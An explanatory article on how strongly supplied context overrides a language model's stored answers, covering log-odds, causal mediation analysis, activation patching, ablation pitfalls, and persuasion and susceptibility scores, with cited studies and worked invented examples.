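# How Strongly Context Sways Language Model Predictions, and What Inside the Model Carries Its Effect

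## What a prediction draws on: the prompt and the trained weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Each prediction depends on the prompt, which changes with every request, and on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterward. Most of the time the two agree, or only one is relevant. But a user may paste in an article that contradicts what the model learned in training, and then the next word has to follow one or the other. Researchers use such conflicts, often artificial ones, to measure how strongly each source influences the prediction. A typical test prompt is "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?"

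### Tokens, probabilities and logits

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, while words in other languages tend to break into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a 12-word German sentence that becomes 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In an example from the same textbook, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so later predictions also draw on the model's own output. Once "all" has been added, the probability of "the" coming next rises to 0.77.

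A model can answer questions just by predicting the next word, because its training text contains many questions followed by answers. After "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". Experimenters often end a prompt with "A:" because the answer should then come immediately. With the France prompt, they can compare the probabilities of "Paris" and "London".

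Probabilities are the last step of the calculation. Just before it, the network produces a raw score for each token, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The bottom line is the same for every token, so it drops out when one compares two of them:

ln [ P(London) / P(Paris) ] = logit(London) − logit(Paris)

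This quantity is the log-odds of London over Paris. If London has a logit of 15 and Paris 13, the log-odds are 2, and London is about 7.4 times as likely. Researchers often prefer this scale because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises London from 50% to 88% of the probability that the two cities share, but adding another 2 raises it only to 98%. If a name has several tokens, researchers can add up the tokens' log-probabilities. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) score whole city names this way in *Memory vs. Context?*, on prompts almost identical to the one about France.

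### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which means a stack of layers with the same internal plan. Before the first layer, a table of embeddings turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still take apart because it is small, the list has 768 entries; in Pythia-6.9B it has 4,096. Every position in the text has its own vector, and the layers add to it rather than replace it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the update at layer *l* as

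x(*l*) = x(*l*−1) + a(*l*) + m(*l*)

where a is what the attention heads contribute and m is what the feed-forward layer contributes. The running sum x is the residual stream. Because everything is addition, whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later ones, unless some later layer writes something that cancels it.

Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at that position and each earlier one, but it cannot use later positions. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position gets. The head then copies information (the "value") from each position in proportion to its share.

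Feed-forward layers, which most papers call MLPs, work on one position at a time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", and the feed-forward layer there combines the two into a representation of the San Francisco landmark. Feed-forward layers also appear to supply facts. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) sketches an idealized case with "Michael Jordan plays", in which a head carries "Michael" to the position of "Jordan" and feed-forward layers there first form a representation of the person, then add basketball. Another head then carries the basketball information to the last position. After the final layer, the model multiplies the last position's vector by an unembedding matrix to produce the logits.

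Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced much of this process for capital cities in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They ran GPT-2 small on 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Two attention heads in late layers attended mostly to the country's name and carried it to the final position. When the researchers decoded the residual stream at that position layer by layer, the country appeared at layer 9 and the capital ranked above it at layer 10. A deep feed-forward layer shifted the stream from the country towards the capital, although one of the two heads could convert some country names into capitals by itself.

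The logit lens decodes the stream early, as if the current layer were the last. A course page from Northeastern University applies it to "Miles Davis plays the", where the most likely next word changes across the layers from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and finally to "trumpet". Ortu and colleagues point out that the method is less reliable in the first layers.

Information found in a model's internal state need not affect its answer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested for an effect by copying the internal state at the final position of one prompt into a run of another and checking whether the answer changed. Copying a state from a prompt about the language of France into the prompt about its capital should change the answer to "French". In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, this began to work reliably at layer 10. Copying a state from the prompt about Japan's capital should change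 the answer to "Tokyo", but this began to work only at layer 20. The state at the final position therefore determines the kind of fact well before it determines the particular answer. Information about the country is already present at the country's own token, where swapping the state in the early and middle layers changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases. The tests covered only four models of modest size and short fill-in-the-blank prompts, so the order of these steps is a safer conclusion than the layer numbers.

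We can't conclude that "Paris" is stored in one place in the network. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that the representation of a subject, such as a country, must pass through before the model can recall a fact about it. These sets are often sparse, with gaps between the layers, and one layer can serve many facts. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that her research group could remove most feed-forward neurons in the layers it examined without changing the predictions much. "Stored in the weights" is therefore best taken as a statement about behaviour, meaning that the model produces "Paris" without help from the prompt.

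If the prompt states "The capital of France is London." before the question, "London" has its own position in the text, and attention heads can copy it from there to later positions. Ortu and colleagues used such prompts, including one that redefines the iPhone as a Google product. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the true answer showed up most strongly at the position of the subject (iPhone), and the false one at the position where the prompt had stated it. Both answers must reach the last position to affect the prediction, and there they contribute to the same sum.

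### Stored answer, context answer and override

For the France prompt, Paris is the stored answer, which the model gives from its trained weights when the test context is absent. London is the context answer, which the supplied context states or implies. ("Context" strictly means all the text before the point of prediction, but in a test it usually means the statement or passage placed before the question.) A prompt contains a context-memory conflict when these two answers contradict each other. If the model answers "London" with the false statement and "Paris" without it, the context has overridden the stored answer.

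Showing that context has overridden a model's knowledge requires two runs, one with the context and one without. If a model never learned the capital of Burkina Faso and repeats whatever city the prompt supplies, there was no knowledge to override. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) therefore advise testers to choose questions separately for each model, based on what that model knows. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are stricter in *Task Matters*, counting something as a model's knowledge only if the model gives the same answer across several rewordings of the question and rejects the alternatives.

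Context can shift a prediction by any amount, but it overrides the learned answer only when it changes which answer the model favors. If the false statement moves the log-odds of London over Paris from −6 to −1, the context has had a large effect, but the answer is still Paris.

The survey distinguishes two other kinds of knowledge conflict. An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between supplied texts, such as two retrieved documents. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) finds that models consistently favour the earlier evidence in these conflicts. An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction within the weights, usually because the training data was inconsistent. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately created such conflicts by training models on invented biographies that gave one person two different universities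 or employers.

Neither the prompt nor the weights should always win a context-memory conflict. The weights are right in the London and Paris example, but stored facts can go out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues cite the case of Argentina's men, who were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final should follow a prompt that reports the new result. But supplied documents can contain errors, and some contain falsehoods planted to mislead the model, so a model that always followed its prompt would be easy to deceive.

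The right balance also depends on what the user asked for. Sun and colleagues kept the underlying facts constant and changed the task. In one task, the model had to answer from what it had learned in training and ignore the accompanying passage. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its stored answer, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted that answer, and 71.8% when the contradiction was far-fetched. In another task, it had to answer from the passage alone. It scored about 31 points lower with far-fetched passages than with ones that matched its stored answers, so the stored answers interfered. Because the same model erred in both directions, it is hard to attribute its errors to a general bias towards either source.

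Augenstein reports tests on facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. Manipulated contexts shifted the models' answers more on the unchanging facts than on the changing ones, even though new context should be more useful for facts that change.

### Two senses of stability

People who study the inside of these models often speak of a stable internal computation, which can mean two things. It can mean a stored answer that stays the same when the context changes, so the model answers "Paris" before the false statement, after it, and after a whole page of false statements. It can also mean a component that does the same job across prompts, whatever the answer is.

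A head can behave in exactly the same way while the model's answer changes. Suppose a head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current words and copies what came next, as some heads in real models roughly do. Given the France prompt, it copies "London". If the statement is changed to "The capital of France is Rome", it copies "Rome". If this head dominates the prediction, then the more reliably it copies, the less stable the answer will be. Such copying can happen even when the text is meaningless. *HeadMem* (2026) took the heads in a Llama model that find relevant passages and tested them on random tokens shown twice, scoring how much attention each head paid to whatever had followed a token the first time. These heads averaged 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the rest.

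Conversely, an answer could stay the same while different parts of the network produce it on different occasions, if recall is as redundant as the work on minimal sets of layers suggests.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) argues that components are highly stable in the second sense. On this view, the weights contain fixed circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task, and the same ones recall a capital whether the question is about France or Germany. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this reuse with 1,000 examples for each of six tasks and five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of heads and feed-forward blocks with the largest estimated effect on the answer. Components selected in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of 88.6% of each selection by one estimation method and 78.4% by another. By the first method, the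 average drops to 38.5% if a component has to be selected in every example. Among individual neurons, reuse was only about 4%.

A component can also recur on a task without being specific to it. With the first method, disabling a task's own recurring components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling those of other tasks, compared with 5.4 points more with the second method. Most of the components that the tasks shared in Llama-3.2-3B were feed-forward blocks, and the few attention heads among them had general-purpose roles.

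## Influential context and causal mediators

A piece of text is an influential context if removing or replacing it changes the model's prediction, as when a false statement changes the answer from "Paris" to "London". An internal state that transmits part of this effect is a causal mediator. Researchers can test a text's influence by editing the prompt, or use attribution scores to estimate how much each word contributes. To test whether an internal state is a mediator, they have to change it while the model runs.

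Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to language models and explained it with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their disease, so part of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin, which is the mediator. To isolate that part, a researcher would need to know how the same patient would have fared on the drug without the extra aspirin. Nobody can observe that in a patient, but a researcher can run a model repeatedly on the same prompt and set an internal state to a different value each time.

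### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the France example, the context is the treatment and some internal state M is the candidate mediator. The outcome Y is the log-odds of the context answer over the stored answer, so the model favours Paris when Y is negative and London when it is positive. Let M₀ be the value that M takes under a neutral context and M₁ its value under the conflicting one. Then

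total effect = Y(conflicting, M₁) − Y(neutral, M₀)

direct effect = Y(conflicting, M₀) − Y(neutral, M₀)

indirect effect = Y(neutral, M₁) − Y(neutral, M₀)

The total effect compares two ordinary runs, so it requires no access to the inside of the network. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, and in their example the prompt "The nurse said that" gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. The log-odds of "he" over "she" therefore rose from about −2.0 to +2.6, a total effect of 4.6. (The paper itself works with ratios of probabilities, which give much larger numbers for the same change.)

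To measure the direct effect, the researcher gives the model the conflicting context but holds M at its neutral value. The effect is "direct" only in that it doesn't pass through M; it still travels through the rest of the network, possibly by many routes. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher gives the model the neutral context and sets only M to the value it would have under the conflicting context.

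Some papers use these terms less strictly. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, defines an indirect effect as the change in output caused by changing the mediator while keeping the input the same. That definition also fits an experiment that starts from the conflicting prompt and resets M, which can give a different value.

### Activation patching in both directions

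Activation patching is the method that Agarwal used to study the recall of capitals: copying an internal state from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure, which for the France prompt goes as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the context, preferably with the same number of tokens so that positions correspond.
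2. Choose a state, such as the output of one attention head at the last position.
3. Run the model on the conflicting prompt and save that state.
4. Run it on the neutral prompt, but overwrite the state with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.
5. Compare Y with its value in the ordinary neutral run, and repeat for other states.

The reverse experiment copies the state from the neutral run into the conflicting run. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first experiment denoising, because it is meant to restore a behaviour (here, answering "London"), and the reverse noising, because it is meant to break that behaviour.

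Suppose the experiments give these (invented) results:

| Context in the prompt | Value of M taken from | Y | London's share of the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral run | −4 | 2% |
| Neutral | Conflicting run | +0.5 | 62% |
| Conflicting | Neutral run | −1.5 | 18% |
| Conflicting | Conflicting run | +2 | 88% |

The total effect is 6. Patching M into the neutral run raises Y by 4.5, which is the indirect effect as defined above. Restoring M's neutral value in the conflicting run lowers Y by 3.5, leaving a direct effect of 2.5. The change in M therefore raises Y by 4.5 when the rest of the network is in its neutral state, but by only 3.5 when the rest is already responding to the false statement. This difference is an interaction. It could arise if M and some other route both feed a later component that needs only one strong signal. Because of the interaction, the direct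 and indirect effects add up to 7, one more than the total.

The figure of 4.5 measures sufficiency. M's conflicting value alone makes the model favour London, but it does not reproduce the whole effect. Necessity is measured by the figure of 3.5. Without M's response, the false statement no longer overrides the stored answer, so M is necessary for the override in this example, although 2.5 of the effect remains.

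If predicting London required both M and another route (a logical AND), patching M into the neutral run would do nothing, while resetting M in the conflicting run would remove the whole effect. If either route were enough (a logical OR), patching M in would produce the whole effect, while resetting it would remove none. A null result in one direction therefore can't rule out a mediator. Interactions can be small, however. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total effect, since the network is not linear.

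A large indirect effect is also less informative when the state occurs later in the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, because its value already reflects the head's output. The vector at the last position after the final layer mediates the entire effect of any context, because the model computes the logits from it.

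Ablation is a cruder intervention that needs only one prompt. The researcher overwrites a state with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks whether the behaviour persists. This removes everything the state contributed, including information that both contexts share, such as the fact that the question is in English or that the answer should be a city.

### States that respond without mediating

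The example can also include a second state, R, which changes even more than M when the false statement appears. Patching R's value from the conflicting run into the neutral run leaves Y at −4, and restoring its neutral value in the conflicting run leaves Y at +2. R therefore responds to the context but does not mediate its effect on this answer, though it might still be a good detector of conflicting statements.

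A later component reads the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and some directions may contribute nothing to the product. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that if a direction contributes nothing to any later component, a change along it has no effect on the prediction, even if the direction clearly distinguishes one prompt from another.

Reading information out of a model is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's internal states, such as whether the prompt contained a false statement. Such a probe would probably succeed on R. Vig and colleagues object that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it, and that it is hard to distinguish what the probe has learned from what the model has learned. According to Mueller and colleagues,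 researchers in many probing studies of the late 2010s never checked their claims by intervening on the model.

The logit lens needs no trained classifier, but like a probe, it can detect information that does not determine the model's answer. If the lens ranks London first at layer 20, then London is decodable there, but later layers may cancel that signal or add a larger one. The lens can also miss a mediator. An early state may affect where later heads attend without decoding to any city name, so patching it would change the answer even though the lens shows nothing relevant. Probes and the lens can find candidate mediators with little compute, and patching can then test them.

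### Words the model has already written

In a single forward pass (one run of the network to predict one token), the words of the prompt are causes, not mediators, because they are fixed before the network starts.

Once the model writes more than one token, its own words can become mediators. Suppose the false statement makes it begin "According to the text, the capital is", and this opening makes "London" more likely. The context has then affected the answer partly through the opening. A researcher can test for this in the same way as for M, without access to the network's internals. The researcher keeps the conflicting context but substitutes the opening that the model writes under the neutral one, then does the reverse. Even the first word can be a mediator, because every later prediction depends on it.

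The same string can be a cause or a mediator. A sentence the model writes is a mediator within the original answer, where it lies between the prompt and the final word. If a user copies that sentence into a new conversation, it becomes part of the prompt and therefore a cause.

### Separating a rule from the words it applies to

A context often supplies both a pattern and particular words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used patching to test whether different attention heads carry the pattern and the words. They gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, all made of random tokens. An equivalent prompt in ordinary words is "lamp rose lamp, iron cup iron, tree fish", which should continue with "tree". The model solved 95% of the random-token problems.

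To find heads that carry the rule, they paired each such prompt with one like "rose lamp lamp, cup iron iron, fish tree". The right continuation is again "tree", but now because the pattern repeats the second word instead of the first. If a head carries only the word "tree", copying its output from the new prompt into the original run should change nothing. If it carries something like "repeat the second word", the original run should now produce "fish", which is wrong for both prompts.

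To find heads that carry the word, the researchers kept the rule and swapped the last two words, so the second prompt ended in "fish tree" and the correct continuation was "fish". Heads that carry the word should make a difference in this test, unlike heads that carry only the rule. The score in both tests was the change in the log-odds of the predicted new answer over the original one, averaged over 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly.

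The high-scoring heads fell into three groups. One group, in early layers, worked at the last word of each complete example and represented that word's role in the pattern. A second, in middle layers, worked at the last position of the prompt and predicted which role comes next. The third, in later layers, retrieved the word that fills that role. When the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads of any group, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Ablating the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had this effect only after almost all heads had been removed.

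These middle-layer heads are different from the copying heads described earlier, which are called induction heads. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the scores for copying, but 0.82 with a measure of how much a head contributes to function vectors, which are compact representations of the task that a set of examples demonstrates. The heads did not separate rule from word perfectly, since their outputs still contained traces of the particular tokens. Because the tokens were random, the study shows how context affects a prediction when the model has no stored answer to compete with it, which is easier than overriding a known fact.

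In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used tasks that do require stored knowledge. In the main task, Llama-3.1 70B saw up to 48 pairs of a description and a word, then had to give the word for a new description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 pairs, it was right 88% of the time. The researchers identified a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the residual stream, whose structure changed little from the middle layers to the late ones. They then corrupted the prompt and restored only the part of the state that lay in this subspace.

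When the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, the patch recovered up to 91% of the log-probability that the right word had lost. It recovered up to 88% when the example words were corrupted and up to 98% when the final description was corrupted. In all three cases, recovery peaked around layers 40 to 42 of 80, and patching random subspaces of the same size recovered much less.

The evidence that the subspace is necessary was weaker. Removing it at the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by somewhat more than 1, which cuts its probability to roughly a third, but performance did not collapse. Keeping only the subspace preserved near-original performance at most layers. The subspace would be expected to be largely sufficient but only partly necessary if other routes carry some of the same information.

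### Baselines, units and backup components

Patching only detects states that differ between the two prompts, so the result depends on the neutral prompt. If the neutral prompt is "The capital of France is Paris", patching will find states that reflect which city is named. If it is a sentence about the weather, patching will also find states that reflect whether any capital is named at all. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying several neutral prompts and noting what each one holds constant.

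The choice matters even more for ablation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit margin of the right answer by 27%, whereas zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions made practically no difference, because the values hardly varied between questions. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information specific to a city such as Paris. The usual comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, so Yavuz recommends also testing replacement values from other questions.

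Damage from a patch can also look like mediation. In the France example, a patch that only disrupted the neutral run could pull Y from −4 towards 0 without conveying anything about London. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately, although they prefer logit differences to other measures. If London's own logit rises, the patch has done more than lower Paris's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that a transplanted value may be incompatible with its new surroundings, and suggests patching unrelated states as a further control.

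Researchers also have to choose which kind of unit to test, and each option has drawbacks. A whole layer is easy to patch but mixes many kinds of information. Neurons are part of the network's design, so researchers can test them one by one, but a meaningful feature often does not correspond to any neuron or small group of them, as Mueller and colleagues note. The feature may instead be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. In some models, a single direction controls whether the model answers from the context or from its stored knowledge. But there are infinitely many directions, and finding a useful one usually requires training an additional tool.

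That freedom can produce false mediators. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how one direction can combine two unrelated ones: a first along which the prompts differ but which has no effect on later components, and a second which would affect later components but along which the prompts do not differ. Patching the combined direction uses the difference along the first to move the state along the second, which changes the answer through a previously dormant pathway. The experiment shows that patching this direction can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses it to produce the answer.

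Backup components create the opposite problem by making real mediators look unimportant. When researchers disable certain attention heads, others that normally contribute little take over part of the work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which this self-repair offset about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 3 to the log-odds would lower them by only 0.9. They argue that the compensation is incomplete, so an important head usually remains visible. Patching in the other direction also helps, because it tests what the head can do without disabling anything.

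Testing components only one at a time can mislead. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-2 completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to", where it should prefer "Mary". They identified three connections between components and removed them from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it from 100% to about 31%.

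### Locating a fact and editing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no connection between the location of the states that mediate recall of a fact and the best place to edit the weights to change that fact.

They located facts with causal tracing, a form of patching that creates a baseline by adding random noise to the subject's representation. When the prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in, adding noise to "Space Needle" lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original state at one position and a few neighbouring layers, and measures how much of the probability returns. For editing they mainly used ROME, which rewrites the weights of a single feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

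Tracing and editing were both run on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, editing was slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

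One reason for the weak relationship could be that ROME worked almost everywhere. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

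Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and editing answer different questions, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where information about the fact is present as the model processes a prompt, while editing shows where a change in the weights can override that information. An edit in one layer can apparently override what several others contribute. The same caution applies to context, since a head that carries "London" from the false statement to the answer need not be the best place to intervene to make the model ignore false statements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, still lists the gap between a validated mechanism and reliable control as an open problem.

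### Whether patching finds the only mechanism

Even when a state passes every test so far, other states can pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough to check every possible explanation. In a network that computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, they found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each subnetwork could be interpreted as a sequence of logical steps in more than 500 ways on average. The number of explanations fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once, so the problem might be less severe in language models, which learn many tasks.

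For the sentences about John and Mary, Chen and colleagues found two sets of connections in GPT-2, each under 4% of the total. Each set got every example right when the researchers switched everything else off. Of the 2,351 connections in either set, only 96 were in both. The researchers argue that neither set is a backup, because both are already active in the normal model.

Their other results suggest that the sets are less independent than their small overlap implies. When the researchers removed the first set from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though nearly all of the second set remained. So either the few shared connections are important or the remaining parts of the model interfere. When the researchers deleted the three connections described earlier from the sets they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. When they excluded those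 connections from the search, it no longer produced any set with accuracy above 80%. They found accurate alternatives only after splitting the task by the order of the names.

Yavuz studied the same issue with two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from the simpler question about the main character changed the model's answer from Scar to Simba. Across 32 cases of this kind in three small models, copying the selected neurons made the model favour the intermediate answer in 28, while copying random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Often a few neurons were enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

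Such alternatives were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight, but the pattern makes sense. If Paris leads London only narrowly, many small changes can reverse the order, and each will look decisive to a researcher who records only which answer wins. Measuring the change in Y reduces this problem because it shows how much each state contributes, whether or not the answer changes.

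The importance of a unique explanation depends on the claim being made. Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model may not need one. In the France example, M still has an effect of 4.5 even if another state's effect is just as large. But the experiment alone can't support the stronger claim that M is the mechanism by which the false statement overrides Paris.

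## Persuasion and susceptibility scores

It helps to know how large a context's effect is before looking for the states that carry it. The log-odds used so far compare only two answers, but a context can also make a third answer more likely. Several recent measures therefore use the whole answer distribution, the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

### How often the stored answer survives

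The older measure is a count. Testers put a contradicting statement before each question and calculate

memorisation ratio = kept / (kept + switched)

where "kept" is the number of questions on which the model still gives its stored answer, and "switched" is the number on which it gives the context answer. If a model keeps 70 answers, switches on 20 and answers something else on 10, its ratio is 0.78.

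The ratio needs only the model's written answers, not its probabilities, but it changes only when the top answer changes. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a context that lowers an answer's probability from 95% to 51%. The answer stays the same, so the ratio shows no influence.

The ratio also excludes responses that match neither the stored answer nor the context answer. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2026) put false facts before questions that take several steps to answer. With Llama-3-8B, 17.9% of the responses matched the stored answer and 18.7% matched the context answer. The resulting ratio of 49% reflects the nearly even split between those two answers, but not the at least 63% of responses that matched neither.

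In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) also objected that the ratio summarises a whole model in one number, so it can't show which contexts are influential or which facts are easy to override. They added that it applies only when the context conflicts with the stored answer, although a context can also strengthen that answer or be irrelevant to it.

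### The persuasion score

Their alternative compares two answer distributions, one with a particular context and one without it:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ P(a | c, q) · ln [ P(a | c, q) / P(a | q) ]

Here c is the context, q is a question about some entity, such as France, and the sum runs over all answers a. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each term is the logarithm of the factor by which the context multiplied an answer's probability, weighted by that answer's new probability. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A score of zero means that the context did not change the probability of any answer.

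Suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities for the capital of France:

| Answer | No context | Context naming London | Context naming Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| London | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Rome | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Other | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the second column, London's probability is 30 times its earlier value, which contributes 0.60 × ln 30 = 2.04 nats. Paris contributes −0.33 and the other answers 0.02, so the persuasion score is about 1.73 nats. The drop from 95% to 51% that the memorisation ratio does not capture would give a persuasion score of at least 0.80 nats.

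The score depends heavily on how unlikely the new answer was before the context was added. If London had started at 0.0002 instead of 0.02, with the difference going to "other", the same final distribution would score 4.47 nats. This is defensible, because it takes more to make a model predict an answer it gave almost no probability. But it also means that tiny differences between tiny probabilities can dominate a comparison.

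*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) avoids this problem by defining its persuasion score as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the midpoint between them and averages the two results. This divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The context naming London would score 0.25, or 0.29 if London had started with a probability of 0.0002.

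### Susceptibility, and what to compare with

Some questions are easier to influence than others. To measure this, Du and colleagues average the persuasion score over many contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) · persuasion(c, q)

where p(c) is the probability of each context. They identify this average with the mutual information between context and answer, which is how much knowing the context reduces one's uncertainty about the answer. It is zero if the answer distribution is the same whatever the context. It can't exceed the entropy of the answers, a measure of their total uncertainty, and it reaches that limit if the context settles the answer completely.

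The average equals the mutual information only under one reading of P(a | q). It has to be the average of the answer distributions over all contexts, which I'll call P̄ here only as a label in the formula. If one uses the context-free distribution P₀ instead, then

average KL divergence from P₀ = mutual information + KL(P̄ ‖ P₀)

The last term disappears only if the contexts, taken together, leave the average distribution where it was without them.

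The difference can be large. If the two contexts in the table are the only ones and are equally likely, the average divergence from the context-free distribution is 1.73 nats, the same as for each context alone. The mutual information is only 0.34 nats, because both contexts lower the probability of Paris by the same amount and differ only in which city gains it. If both contexts named London and had identical effects, the mutual information would be zero, even though each overrides the stored answer.

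Du and colleagues explicitly define P(a | q) as the average over contexts in the first version of their paper. They estimate it by treating the contexts in their sample as equally likely. Their scores are therefore consistent with the mutual information, but the persuasion score of one context depends on which other contexts are in the sample.

Later papers treat the two distributions as interchangeable. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, describe the older score as a comparison of the distributions before and after the context. Liu and colleagues begin with the mutual information, but in their derivation they switch to the distribution given the question alone. Comparing persuasion scores from different papers therefore requires checking which reference distribution each one used.

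### Results on 122 topics

Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital" and "official language", from YAGO, a large database of facts. For each relation they collected 100 entities, half of them real and half invented by GPT-4, such as a person called Udo König. They wrote 600 contexts per relation, divided equally into plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), assertive ones ("Definitely, the capital of X is Y") and negations ("The capital of X is not Y"). Each entity appeared in six contexts.

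Each relation had two open questions and two yes–no questions. The researchers ran them on six Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To save computation, they used the distribution over the next token instead of full answers. This works badly when the stored answer and the context answer begin with the same token.

Contexts that mentioned the entity in the question were more persuasive than those that did not, as one would hope, since a statement about Slovenia should have little effect on an answer about France. Depending on the model, the difference was statistically significant for 95 to 100% of the relations with open questions and 83 to 100% with yes–no questions. The difference also grew with model size.

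Assertive wording made contexts more persuasive on yes–no questions, but generally not on open ones. Negation had a significant effect for most relations in Pythia-6.9B, but it made contexts more persuasive for some and less persuasive for others. Du and colleagues suspect that the models partly respond to single words, with "definitely" making "Yes" more likely and "not" making "No" more likely. If so, the effect of assertive wording is little evidence that confident claims are better at overriding facts.

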